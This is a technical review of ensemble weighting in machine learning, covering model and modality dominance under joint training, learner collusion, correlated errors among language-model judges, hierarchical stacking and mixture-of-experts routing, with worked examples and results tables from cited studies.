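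A low weight can thus cause a member's poor quality as well as result from it. The size of this effect depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent keeps a constant factor like $w_j$ in the gradient, but optimisers such as Adam cancel much of it by dividing each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size.

The weights can also be slow to recover. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, study networks in which a router weights several subnetworks, called experts. Their basic model has a single target and one set of weights, so it also describes an ensemble whose weights don't depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax, and each expert's gradient is its weight multiplied by the shared error.

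With two experts, a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its square. If the neglected expert has a steady advantage, recovering from a weight of 0.001 takes about ten times as long as recovering from 0.01. With more experts, recovery is much faster in some conditions. Xu and colleagues also prove that when the experts keep learning in this model, every weight settles above zero, but a neglected expert may not recover a useful weight before training ends. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a related model in which training pushes the weights towards one-hot.

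*Robust Experts* (2025) explains that the imbalance can begin with random starting values, which give some experts more weight before training starts. Those experts then receive larger gradients, improve faster and gain still more weight. Others may receive no gradient if the router never selects them, a problem known as gradient starvation. Designers counter it by adding noise to the router's scores or by limiting how many inputs each expert can process.

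### Model dominance can occur even with equal weights

In score averaging, one member can take over without any change in the weights. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, call this model dominance. Their ensembles averaged the members' raw scores with fixed, equal weights. To move gradually from independent to joint training, they minimised

$$\lambda \times \text{(ensemble's loss)} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{(average of the members' losses)}$$

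Setting $\lambda$ to zero trains the members independently, and setting it to one trains them jointly.

They tested three ensembles of DenseNets, a type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. Each ensemble used about the same amount of memory, so the more members an ensemble had, the smaller they were. The table gives the percentage of test images each ensemble got wrong.

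| Ensemble | Independent ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | Joint ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 large members | 17.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| 8 medium members | 19.9 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| 16 small members | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |

Under fully joint training, one member did well by itself on both the training and the test data, while all the others did badly. In every trial, the member with the lowest error after three passes through the training data was dominant at the end. In another experiment, with ten small convolutional networks, only one developed strong filters in its first layer.

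Webb and colleagues attribute the effect to score averaging, which lets one very confident member determine the result. Suppose four members with equal weights choose between two classes. One favours the correct class by a margin of 20, and the other three are undecided, with margins of zero. The average margin is 5, so the ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.993. Each member receives a training signal of only 0.0017 because the ensemble has almost no error left to correct. An undecided member training alone would receive 0.5, about 300 times as much.

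Adding a little independent training changes this, because part of each member's signal then depends on its own error. With $\lambda = 0.9$, each undecided member's signal is about eight times as large as under fully joint training. This fits the experiments, where dominance appeared abruptly at $\lambda = 1$. Yet all three ensembles were less accurate at $\lambda = 0.9$ than with independent training, so dominance is unlikely to be the whole reason joint training fails. Jeffares and colleagues regard dominance as a symptom of learner collusion, their name for the cancelling shifts in jointly trained members' outputs.

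Dominance also requires members that can fit the data alone. Webb and colleagues found no dominance in an ensemble of 256 tiny networks, each with four hidden units, that classified images of clothing. The ensemble had an error of 16.3% when its members were trained independently. Joint training brought the error close to the 10.2% of a single large network with the same number of parameters.

An earlier experiment shows a similar pattern. In *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks*, Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot (2017) jointly trained two DenseNets on CIFAR-100 by averaging their scores. The members' errors had a mean of 52.7% and a standard deviation of 23 points. With only two members, this implies errors of roughly 30% and 76% if 23 is the population standard deviation, or roughly 36% and 69% if it is the sample standard deviation.

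One member dominated this ensemble, but the weights were not one-hot. The ensemble's error was 22.3%, well below that of its better member, so the weaker member was still helping even though it got most images wrong on its own.

With four members, the mean individual error rose to 74.4%, while the ensemble's error was 22.6%. A single network trained separately had an error of 23.1%, so training four networks jointly was barely better than training one. Averaging the scores of four separately trained networks gave an error of 18.4%.

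Dutt and colleagues also tried a version that seemed to train the members jointly but averaged their log probabilities. Webb and colleagues examined the code and showed that this version was equivalent to independent training, except for the size of the training steps. Its four members had nearly identical errors, averaging 22.3% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the ensemble's error was 17.6%. Both versions used the same networks and data, which suggests that the joint loss caused the imbalance.

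### One type of input can dominate in the same way

Recent evidence comes mostly from multimodal networks, which process several types of input, or modalities, such as images and sound. Typically each modality has its own branch, and later layers combine the branches' features. The branches learn from a shared error, although some cannot make a prediction by themselves and so are not ensemble members in the strict sense. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) shows that in a simplified network the shared error is the only link between the branches during training, and concludes that a much better branch will dominate the learning signal.

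Shao and Shi (2025), in *Representation Space Constrained Learning with Modality Decoupling for Multimodal Object Detection*, analyse networks that detect objects in paired visible and infrared images. They argue that combining the branches weakens the learning signal for both modalities, and more so for the poorer one.

Suppose the weaker branch contributes a score of 1 towards the correct answer and the stronger branch contributes 3. Trained alone, they would have errors of 0.269 and 0.047. Together their score is 4 and the shared error is 0.018, so the weaker branch's signal is 15 times smaller than it would be alone, and the stronger branch's is 2.6 times smaller. This assumes that both branches favour the correct answer. When one is wrong, the shared error can be larger than the other branch's own error, and the other branch then gets a stronger signal than it would alone.

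According to *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026), jointly trained multimodal networks often do worse than their best single-modality component. The paper also cites a proof that joint training learns only some of the modalities when the data come from a simple statistical model.

The modality that dominates may not be the most informative one. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes the "greedy learner" hypothesis that networks favour whichever modality reduces the loss fastest. A slower modality may contain information that the network never learns to use. In that case, even testing its trained branch would underestimate what the modality could have contributed.

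Many methods try to restore balance by shrinking the dominant branch's gradient or enlarging the weaker one's. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* reports that shrinking works better in practice and that enlarging alone has been ineffective. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* cites theoretical work suggesting that adjusting gradients cannot fully correct the bias, because an early phase of learning from one modality has lasting effects. *PDMP* (2026) questions whether balance should be the goal and proposes prioritizing the modality that performs best.

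## What can equal weights mean?

Equal weights that a designer fixes in advance carry no information about the members. Krüger gives several reasons to start from equal weights: the record of past forecasts may be short, forecasters may join or leave the group, and the method that did best last year may not do best this year.

Learned equal weights do carry some information. Take two members and squared error. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the members' expected losses and $D$ the expected squared difference between their outputs. The best weight for member 1 is

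$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{S_2 - S_1}{2D}$$

or the nearer of zero and one if the formula gives a number outside that range. The weight is exactly one half when the two members have the same expected loss. Equal learned weights therefore show that the members do equally well on average, but not whether they do well on the same inputs. If the members are identical, $D$ is zero and any split is equally good.

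With three or more members, equal performance does not guarantee that equal weights are best. Krüger proves that they are best if all members have the same expected loss and every pair of members disagrees by the same amount. If three members are equally accurate but two are copies of each other, the best weight for the third is one half, and the copies share the other half.

### Three ensembles with the same output

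Consider three ensembles, A, B and C, each with two members and equal weights. All three give the correct class a probability of 0.7 on every input, so their log loss is always $-\log 0.7$, or 0.357. In A, both members always give 0.7. In B, member 1 gives 0.9 on one half of the data and 0.5 on the other half, and member 2 does the reverse. In C, member 1 always gives 0.9 and member 2 always gives 0.5.

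| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, first and second half | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Member 2, first and second half | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Best weights for log loss | any split | exactly 1/2 each | 1 and 0 |
| Diversity (squared error) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Log loss without member 1 | 0.357 | 0.399 | 0.693 |
| Log loss without member 2 | 0.357 | 0.399 | 0.105 |

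If the designer fixed the weights in advance, the ensemble could be any of the three. If a stacking procedure learned them, the ensemble can't be C, because stacking would have put all the weight on member 1. It could still be A or B, and Atto says uniform weights do not distinguish between those two cases.

In B, the best weights are exactly equal because of the logarithm. Shifting weight towards member 1 raises the ensemble's probability on the first half and lowers it by the same amount on the second half. The fall adds more to the log loss than the rise removes. But the net increase is tiny, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 giving a log loss of 0.358, so a small sample could easily produce unequal weights in B.

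Removing one member shows how the three ensembles differ. In A, the designer could delete either member and halve the computation. In B, deleting either one raises the log loss by 12%. In C, deleting member 1 nearly doubles the loss, while deleting member 2 cuts it by more than two thirds.

### Diversity does not show which member is right

Diversity, the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, might seem to be a simpler way to tell these ensembles apart. For squared error it has a convenient form. Let $f_j$ be member $j$'s output, $\bar f = \sum_j w_j f_j$ the ensemble's output and $y$ the correct answer. Each member's error splits into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

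$$f_j - y = (f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring both sides, multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$\sum_j w_j (f_j - y)^2 = \sum_j w_j (f_j - \bar f)^2 + (\bar f - y)^2 + 2(\bar f - y)\sum_j w_j (f_j - \bar f)$$

The last sum is zero, because the members' weighted distances from their own average cancel. Rearranging gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_j w_j (f_j - y)^2 - \sum_j w_j (f_j - \bar f)^2$$

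The ensemble's loss is the members' average loss minus their spread around the ensemble's output. Jeffares and colleagues credit this result to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby, but Krüger traces it to Engle in 1983 or earlier.

Jeffares and colleagues extend it to any loss that is twice differentiable. Diversity is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\, (\mathbf{f}_j - \bar{\mathbf{f}})^{\mathsf T}\, H_j\, (\mathbf{f}_j - \bar{\mathbf{f}})$$

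where $H_j$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at some point between the member's output and the ensemble's. Diversity is still a spread around the ensemble's output, but the curvature of the loss now scales it. For squared error with a single output, the second derivative is 2 and the formula reduces to the one above. If the loss is convex, diversity cannot be negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member. It can still be much worse than its best member, as C shows.

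With squared error, the diversity term does not depend on $y$, so a designer can measure diversity on unlabeled inputs. Krüger proves the same for all kernel scores, including the Brier score. With log loss, diversity does depend on $y$ when the ensemble averages probabilities. For example, if two members give class one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their diversity is 0.043 when class one is correct and 0.294 when class two is.

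In ensemble A, diversity is zero. In B and C, each member is always 0.2 away from the ensemble's output, so diversity is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, in both. Looking at individual inputs doesn't distinguish B from C either, because on every input one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.5. B and C differ in whether the same member always gives 0.9, and diversity doesn't depend on which member gives which output.

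An average over the dataset also doesn't show which inputs the members disagree on. Suppose the members give 1.0 and 0.4 on four ninths of the inputs and both give 0.7 on the rest. The ensemble's output is still 0.7 everywhere and its average diversity is still 0.04, but the members agree completely on most of the data.

For two members with equal weights, diversity is also the average increase in loss from removing one of them, since removing either leaves the other by itself. In B, removing either member raises the log loss by 0.043. In C, removing member 1 raises it by 0.336 and removing member 2 lowers it by 0.251, which again averages to an increase of 0.043. Diversity alone therefore doesn't show that member 2 in C makes the ensemble worse.

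### Different language models often make the same mistakes

Few real ensembles are exactly like A, but ensembles of language models can resemble it more than their designers expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

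When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On HuggingFace the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessing implies. But one Google model and one Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

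Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing the most accurate models for an ensemble therefore tends to make its members' errors more alike.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. An equal vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

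Their conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above the models' average accuracy, so it would help someone who did not know which model was best. They also argue that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

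Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information an equal vote contains. If $k$ members' errors all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of $\phi$, the variance of their average is $(1 + (k-1)\phi)/k$ times that of a single member. The number of independent members that would give the same variance is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

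Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The equal vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may not be plain mistakes, because many items are ambiguous and the reference answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent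 votes.

In this panel, a weight of one ninth is a poor guide to what a judge adds. Removing any one of six of the nine judges raised the panel's accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Weighting each judge by its accuracy hardly helped, bringing the panel to 72.2%. The weights make very little difference in a panel whose errors are this strongly correlated, and none in ensemble A.

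A formula for three voters shows how correlation reduces the benefit of an equal vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, assumes that each voter is right with probability $p$ and that some cases are harder than others for all voters at once. If the cases' difficulty follows a Beta distribution and the voters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the majority is right with probability

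$$p\,\big[p(1-\rho) + \rho\big]\,\frac{3 - \rho - 2p(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

If three voters are each right with probability $p = 0.6$, their majority is right 64.8% of the time when they are independent, 61.3% when their correlation is 0.39 and 60% when they are identical. The three voters in the paper had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters.

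*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' errors are correlated, adding voters cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. It assumes that each voter has a hidden score and makes a mistake when the score falls below a threshold. If each voter is right 70% of the time and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the combined vote of even an unlimited number of them would be wrong in about 23% of cases.

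Equal votes can still work well when errors overlap only partly. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers at city council meetings with three classifiers built on the same underlying model but given different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made, and the equal vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. Members can thus complement one another even when they share a model, and they may not do so just because their models come from different companies.

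A single error correlation can also be misleading. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and allows errors to overlap to different degrees on good cases and bad ones. Members of a committee that reviews code, for example, might wrongly reject different pieces of sound code but miss the same bugs. The paper keeps the votes equal and adjusts how many approvals a case needs according to how serious each kind of mistake is.

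### Errors that cancel

In a fourth arrangement, the members' average is right even though no member ever is. In ensemble D, as in C, member 1 always gives 0.9 and member 2 always gives 0.5, but in D these numbers are probabilities of rain, and it rains on a random 70% of days. Member 1 overstates the chance by 0.2 and member 2 understates it by 0.2, so their average of 0.7 is exactly right every day.

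The best weights are now equal, because only an equal mixture gives 0.7. The ensemble's log loss is 0.611, and it rises to 0.693 without member 1 and to 0.765 without member 2. Both members therefore help, whereas in C member 2 did harm with the same outputs. The squared-error diversity is again 0.04.

D also shows that the meaning of equal learned weights depends on the loss. Under squared error, both members have an expected loss of 0.25, as the formula for two members requires. Under log loss, the best weights are equal even though member 2 is better by itself, with a loss of 0.693 against 0.765 for member 1.

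Errors can cancel by luck, as they did in the COVID-19 forecasts for Massachusetts, or because of how the designer trains the members.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to learner collusion, in which shifts in the members' outputs cancel out. Suppose two members have both learned to predict 10 for some input. If one shifts to 15 and the other to 5, the ensemble still predicts 10, but its diversity rises from 0 to 25. The members now look very different, although they have learned the same thing.

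To study this, they trained ensembles on the same mixture of losses as Webb and colleagues, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. The mixture can also be written as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta} = \text{(members' average loss)} - \beta \times \text{(diversity)}$$

As before, zero means independent training and one means joint training. Values above one would reward diversity by more than it adds to the members' average loss. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective then has no minimum for losses with no upper limit, such as squared error and log loss, because moving the members' predictions further apart would lower it indefinitely.

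They first compared the two extremes on ImageNet with eight kinds of network. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the ensemble's most probable class is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five most probable.

| Member network | Members | Top-1, independent | Top-1, joint | Top-5, independent | Top-5, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
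| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 88.4 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6 | 60.8 | 89.5 | 81.4 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (0.5×) | 10 | 61.0 | 53.4 | 81.9 | 74.9 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (1×) | 5 | 68.6 | 62.0 | 87.6 | 81.6 |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.3 | 42.7 | 78.7 | 65.2 |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.4 | 57.3 | 86.8 | 78.3 |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.3 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 76.8 |

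Joint training was worse in every case, by between 4 and 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

They then looked for signs of collusion in ensembles trained on four tabular datasets to predict a number. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ and rose sharply as $\beta$ approached one. It was often much larger than the ensemble's own squared error, so the members were further from one another than the ensemble was from the correct answers.

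The next test measured how much of this diversity came from constant shifts. For each member, Jeffares and colleagues calculated how far its average output was from the ensemble's average output:

$$b_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_j(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f(x_i)$$

Subtracting $b_j$ from all of member $j$'s outputs leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, because these corrections cancel across members. Under joint training, the correction typically removed about half of the diversity. The remaining half could be useful disagreement, or it could be shifts that vary with the input, which this test cannot detect.

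The same correction shows how B differs from D. In D, it moves both members to 0.7 and removes all the diversity. In B, it changes nothing because each member already averages 0.7, so the diversity stays at 0.04.

If members' errors cancel, removing some of the members should greatly increase the ensemble's error. Jeffares and colleagues dropped random sets of members from each trained ensemble 100 times and measured the average increase in test error. The increase was large when $\beta$ was close to one and small otherwise. This makes it harder to measure a member's contribution by removing it. In the example with predictions of 15 and 5, if the correct answer is 10, removing either member raises the squared error from 0 to 25, so each member looks essential, but mostly because it offsets the other's shift.

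These tests show that collusion happens, but not that it makes joint training less accurate. To examine whether it does, Jeffares and colleagues compared the ensemble's training and test losses on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gap grew under joint training, which suggests overfitting. On one of the tabular datasets, however, the rise in diversity had little effect on the test error, so collusion is not always harmful.

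### Later work disputes the explanation

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, object that joint training does not reward cancelling shifts. If two members shift in opposite directions and the ensemble's output stays the same, diversity rises, but by the decomposition the members' average loss rises by the same amount. The ensemble's loss, which is all that joint training minimises, does not change. Joint training permits such shifts, but something else, such as chance or the path training takes, has to produce them.

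They also report a case in which a joint objective works well. Their network identifies speech sounds and words from magnetic recordings of brain activity. It processes 10 or 100 recordings of the same stimulus, averages the raw scores and learns from the error of the average. This was the most accurate method in six of seven settings. With groups of 100 recordings, it identified 64.1% of speech sounds, averaged over the classes, compared with 11.3% for a network trained on single recordings, with its probabilities averaged afterwards.

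This result is weaker evidence against collusion than it may seem, because a single network processes every recording with the same parameters. It therefore cannot learn a constant upward shift for one recording and a downward shift for another. Such shifts accounted for about half of the diversity in Jeffares and colleagues' jointly trained ensembles.

*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) looked for collusion among the members of an ensemble that predicts properties of molecules. It compared training with gradients flowing through the ensemble's prediction and training with those gradients blocked, which prevents members from colluding. On one property, the ensemble's error was 0.0190 with the gradients and 0.0191 without them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

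Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, which is that joint training fails to minimise even the training loss. They fine-tuned ensembles of eight members on multiple-choice questions. Each member was a small set of parameters added to the same language model, and the ensemble averaged the members' probabilities with equal weights. The table gives the losses on the training data for Qwen3-4B, using Jeffares and colleagues' definition of $\beta$. Diversity is the difference between the two losses.

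| $\beta$ | Ensemble's loss | Members' average loss | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint) | 0.261 | 4.366 | 4.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.157 | 0.384 | 0.227 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Joint training had the highest ensemble loss, although it was the only method that aimed to minimise only that loss. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted ensemble would have a low loss on its training data. The loss at $\beta = 0.7$ does not follow the trend because one member fitted the data poorly.

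Lin and colleagues trace the failure to the weak training signal for members that contribute only a small share of the total probability given to the correct answer. Suppose seven members give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the eighth gives it 0.001. The eighth member's share is about 0.00016, so it learns almost nothing from its mistake. With $\beta = 0.9$, the objective also scores each member separately, which makes the eighth member's signal about 80 times as large.

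Some members became almost useless as a result. In a jointly trained ensemble based on Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight members gave the same answer letter to every question in one benchmark. On that benchmark, every member had a higher log loss than uniform guessing, even though their average predicted well. All eight had a weight of one eighth throughout.

Both explanations may be right in different settings, since Jeffares and colleagues measured overfitting in image classifiers and Lin and colleagues fine-tuned language models. Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but joint training was the least accurate method for all four language models they tested. Adding members made joint training worse. For Llama 3.2-3B, going from 8 to 16 members raised its loss on new questions from 0.61 to 0.96, while the same change with $\beta = 0.9$ lowered the loss from 0.43 to 0.39.

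## Do weights that change with the input show who contributed?

A constant weight is the same for every input, so it cannot show that a member is good on some inputs and poor on others. In ensemble B, where each member is strong on one half of the data, the best constant weights are equal and the log loss is 0.357. Giving each member all the weight on the half where it is strong would lower the log loss to 0.105, and the weights would then show which member is strong on each half.

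With input-dependent weights, the ensemble's probability for outcome $y$ given input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j(x)\, p_j(y \mid x)$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one at every input. Such weights can reveal members that constant weights hide. The specialist that was best on 35% of inputs had a constant weight of zero, but on its own inputs its best weight is one, however rare those inputs are.

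### The best weight at a single input

Yao and colleagues give an example with two members, in which the one that is worse on average is better for many inputs. Let $x$ be a random number between zero and one, and let an event occur with probability $x$. The flat member always gives the event a probability of 0.5, and the square-root member gives it $\sqrt{x}$. The square-root member has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the flat member is better whenever $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.67.

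The flat member is therefore better on 42% of inputs, yet its best constant weight is only about 0.16. Changing the weights can move the ensemble's probability anywhere between the two members' probabilities, so the flat member's best weight at each input is the one that brings the ensemble's probability closest to $x$.

| $x$ (true probability) | Flat member | Square-root member | Better member | Best weight for the flat member |
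|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | square-root | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | flat | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.77 | flat | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.89 | square-root | 0.24 |

The flat member's best weight averages 0.44 over all inputs, nearly three times its constant weight. At $x = 0.8$ it gets about a quarter of the weight, although it is the worse member there, because mixing it in lowers the ensemble's probability from 0.89 to 0.8. So even the best weight at an input does not measure how good a member is at that input.

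### How much the right choice of member can gain

Yao and colleagues also prove how much an ensemble can gain by using only the best member for each input. Let $\rho$ be the largest proportion of inputs on which any one member is best. Compared with the best constant weights, the average log score rises by at least

$$-\log \rho$$

apart from an error of the order of $\epsilon + e^{-L}$. As before, $L$ measures how far the best member leads and $\epsilon$ is the proportion of cases in which the lead is smaller. The theorem assumes that the designer knows exactly which inputs belong to which member. It also requires the best member to lead for almost any outcome that might occur at that input, so a lucky guess does not count.

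For two specialists that each lead on half of the inputs, $\rho$ is one half and the gain is about $\log 2$, or 0.693. Constant weights of one half roughly halve the probability of the correct answer, and choosing the right specialist for each input restores it.

The error term can be large when the lead is small. If the better specialist's probability is always $R$ times the other's, the exact gain is

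$$\log 2 - \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

In ensemble B, $R$ is 1.8 and the gain is 0.251. With $R = 20$ it would be 0.644.

### Why separate weights for each group overfit

In practice the designer has to learn from data which member is best for which inputs. The obvious method is to divide the inputs into groups, such as patients by age or polls by state, and run stacking separately in each group. Yao and colleagues call this "no pooling" and call ordinary stacking "complete pooling".

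Weights fitted separately to each group are unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose an event always has a probability of 0.5, and two members give it 0.6 and 0.4 in every group. The best weights are then equal in every group. But in a group of three cases, the event's observed frequency can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These all lie outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the mixture that fits each group best puts all its weight on one member. Reading these weights as contributions would wrongly suggest that the members specialise perfectly in different groups.

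If the weights can change freely with a continuous input, every case is effectively its own group. For each case, stacking then puts all the weight on whichever member happened to give the actual outcome the highest probability.

### Hierarchical stacking

Hierarchical stacking, proposed by Yao and colleagues, lets each group have its own weights but pulls them towards a shared average, most strongly in groups with little data. This compromise is called partial pooling.

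The designer first fits every member to all the groups together and computes the probabilities $p_{j,i}$ as in ordinary stacking. Each group $g$ then gets its own set of weights, which a softmax computes from unrestricted numbers $\alpha_{g,j}$:

$$w_{g,j} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{g,j}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{g,l}}}$$

One member serves as the reference, with $\alpha = 0$ in every group. For the others, the method assumes that the groups' values follow a normal distribution:

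$$\alpha_{g,j} \sim \text{normal}(\mu_j, \sigma_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the member's average over groups and $\sigma_j$ is how much it varies between them. As $\sigma_j$ approaches zero, every group has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. As $\sigma_j$ grows without limit, the groups become independent. Hierarchical stacking estimates $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the data together with the weights. It draws many plausible sets of weights and averages them, because a search for the most probable values would always end at $\sigma_j = 0$, where the probability density is infinite.

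The result for a group is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{separate}}/\lambda^2 + \mu/\sigma^2}{1/\lambda^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the uncertainty of the group's own estimate and shrinks with the square root of its size. Suppose there are two members with equal weights on average ($\mu = 0$), $\sigma$ is one, and a group's own data suggest $\alpha = 3$, a weight of 0.95. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the pooled weight is 0.92. In a group with a sixteenth of the data, $\lambda$ is 2 and the pooled weight is 0.65. The smaller group's weight is closer to equal because there is less evidence, even though its own data point to the same specialisation.

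### Experiments with wells, polls and stars

Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic. Five regression models predicted whether a household would switch to a neighbour's well. One model fitted households with high arsenic levels poorly, and hierarchical stacking gave it especially little weight for them. Weights fitted without pooling followed the same pattern but were nearly all zero or one. They also changed sharply for people with at least a high school education, who made up only 7% of respondents. Over 50 random splits of the data, hierarchical stacking had the best average log score on new households, and stacking without pooling had the worst calibration.

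In a larger experiment, eight candidate models forecast polls for the 2016 US presidential election in 50 states over 40 weeks, predicting each poll from data at least a week old. Each model had a separate weight in each state, so 400 weights had to be estimated from only the previous four weeks of predictions. Over the whole campaign, hierarchical stacking had the best log score, followed by ordinary stacking, stacking without pooling, and choosing a single model. Hierarchical stacking's lead was largest early in the year, when there were few polls. It did about as well as ordinary stacking in states with few polls and better in states with more polls.

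Even the state weights don't fully show how much each model contributed. Six of the eight models were variations on a seventh, and weight can shift between similar members within a state, as it can across a whole dataset. The weights also varied only by state and date, so if two models had specialised in different kinds of poll within each state, their weights could have been equal in every state, as in ensemble B.

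*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (Lamirel, Moya and colleagues, 2026) shows how such weights can be both informative and misleading. It combined three models that estimate a star's mass or radius from its temperature, surface gravity, composition and brightness, using 488 stars, a fifth of which were kept for testing. For mass, a neural network had the most weight among cool stars and stars with high gravity, where training data were scarce. A Gaussian process, which assumes that similar stars have similar masses, had the most weight where the relationship was smooth. The ensemble's log score was 0.034 better than the best single model's, with a standard error of 0.024.

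For radius, the Gaussian process had an even larger share of the weight. Yet all three models had nearly the same log score on the test stars, and combining them brought no clear benefit. The Gaussian process's large weights therefore did not mean that the ensemble would have predicted radius much worse without it.

### Routers and load balancing

Many large language models compute input-dependent weights inside the network. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer's output is

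$$h(x) = \sum_{j \in T(x)} g_j(x)\, f_j(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $f_j(x)$ is an expert's output and $g_j(x)$ is its gate value, the weight from the router. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, and its routers choose eight experts per token. An expert's output is a list of numbers for the next layer, not an answer, so an expert has no stand-alone accuracy.

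How often routers choose an expert partly reflects a decision by the designers. If a few experts handle most tokens, the processors that hold the others stand idle, and Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, note that this can slow the model or force it to drop tokens. Designers therefore use load balancing to spread tokens evenly. A common method adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to

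$$N \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j P_j$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $u_j$ is expert $j$'s share of the routed tokens and $P_j$ is the average probability that the router gives it. The sum equals one when usage is even and approaches $N$ when one expert takes everything. Another method raises the selection scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones, without changing the gate values.

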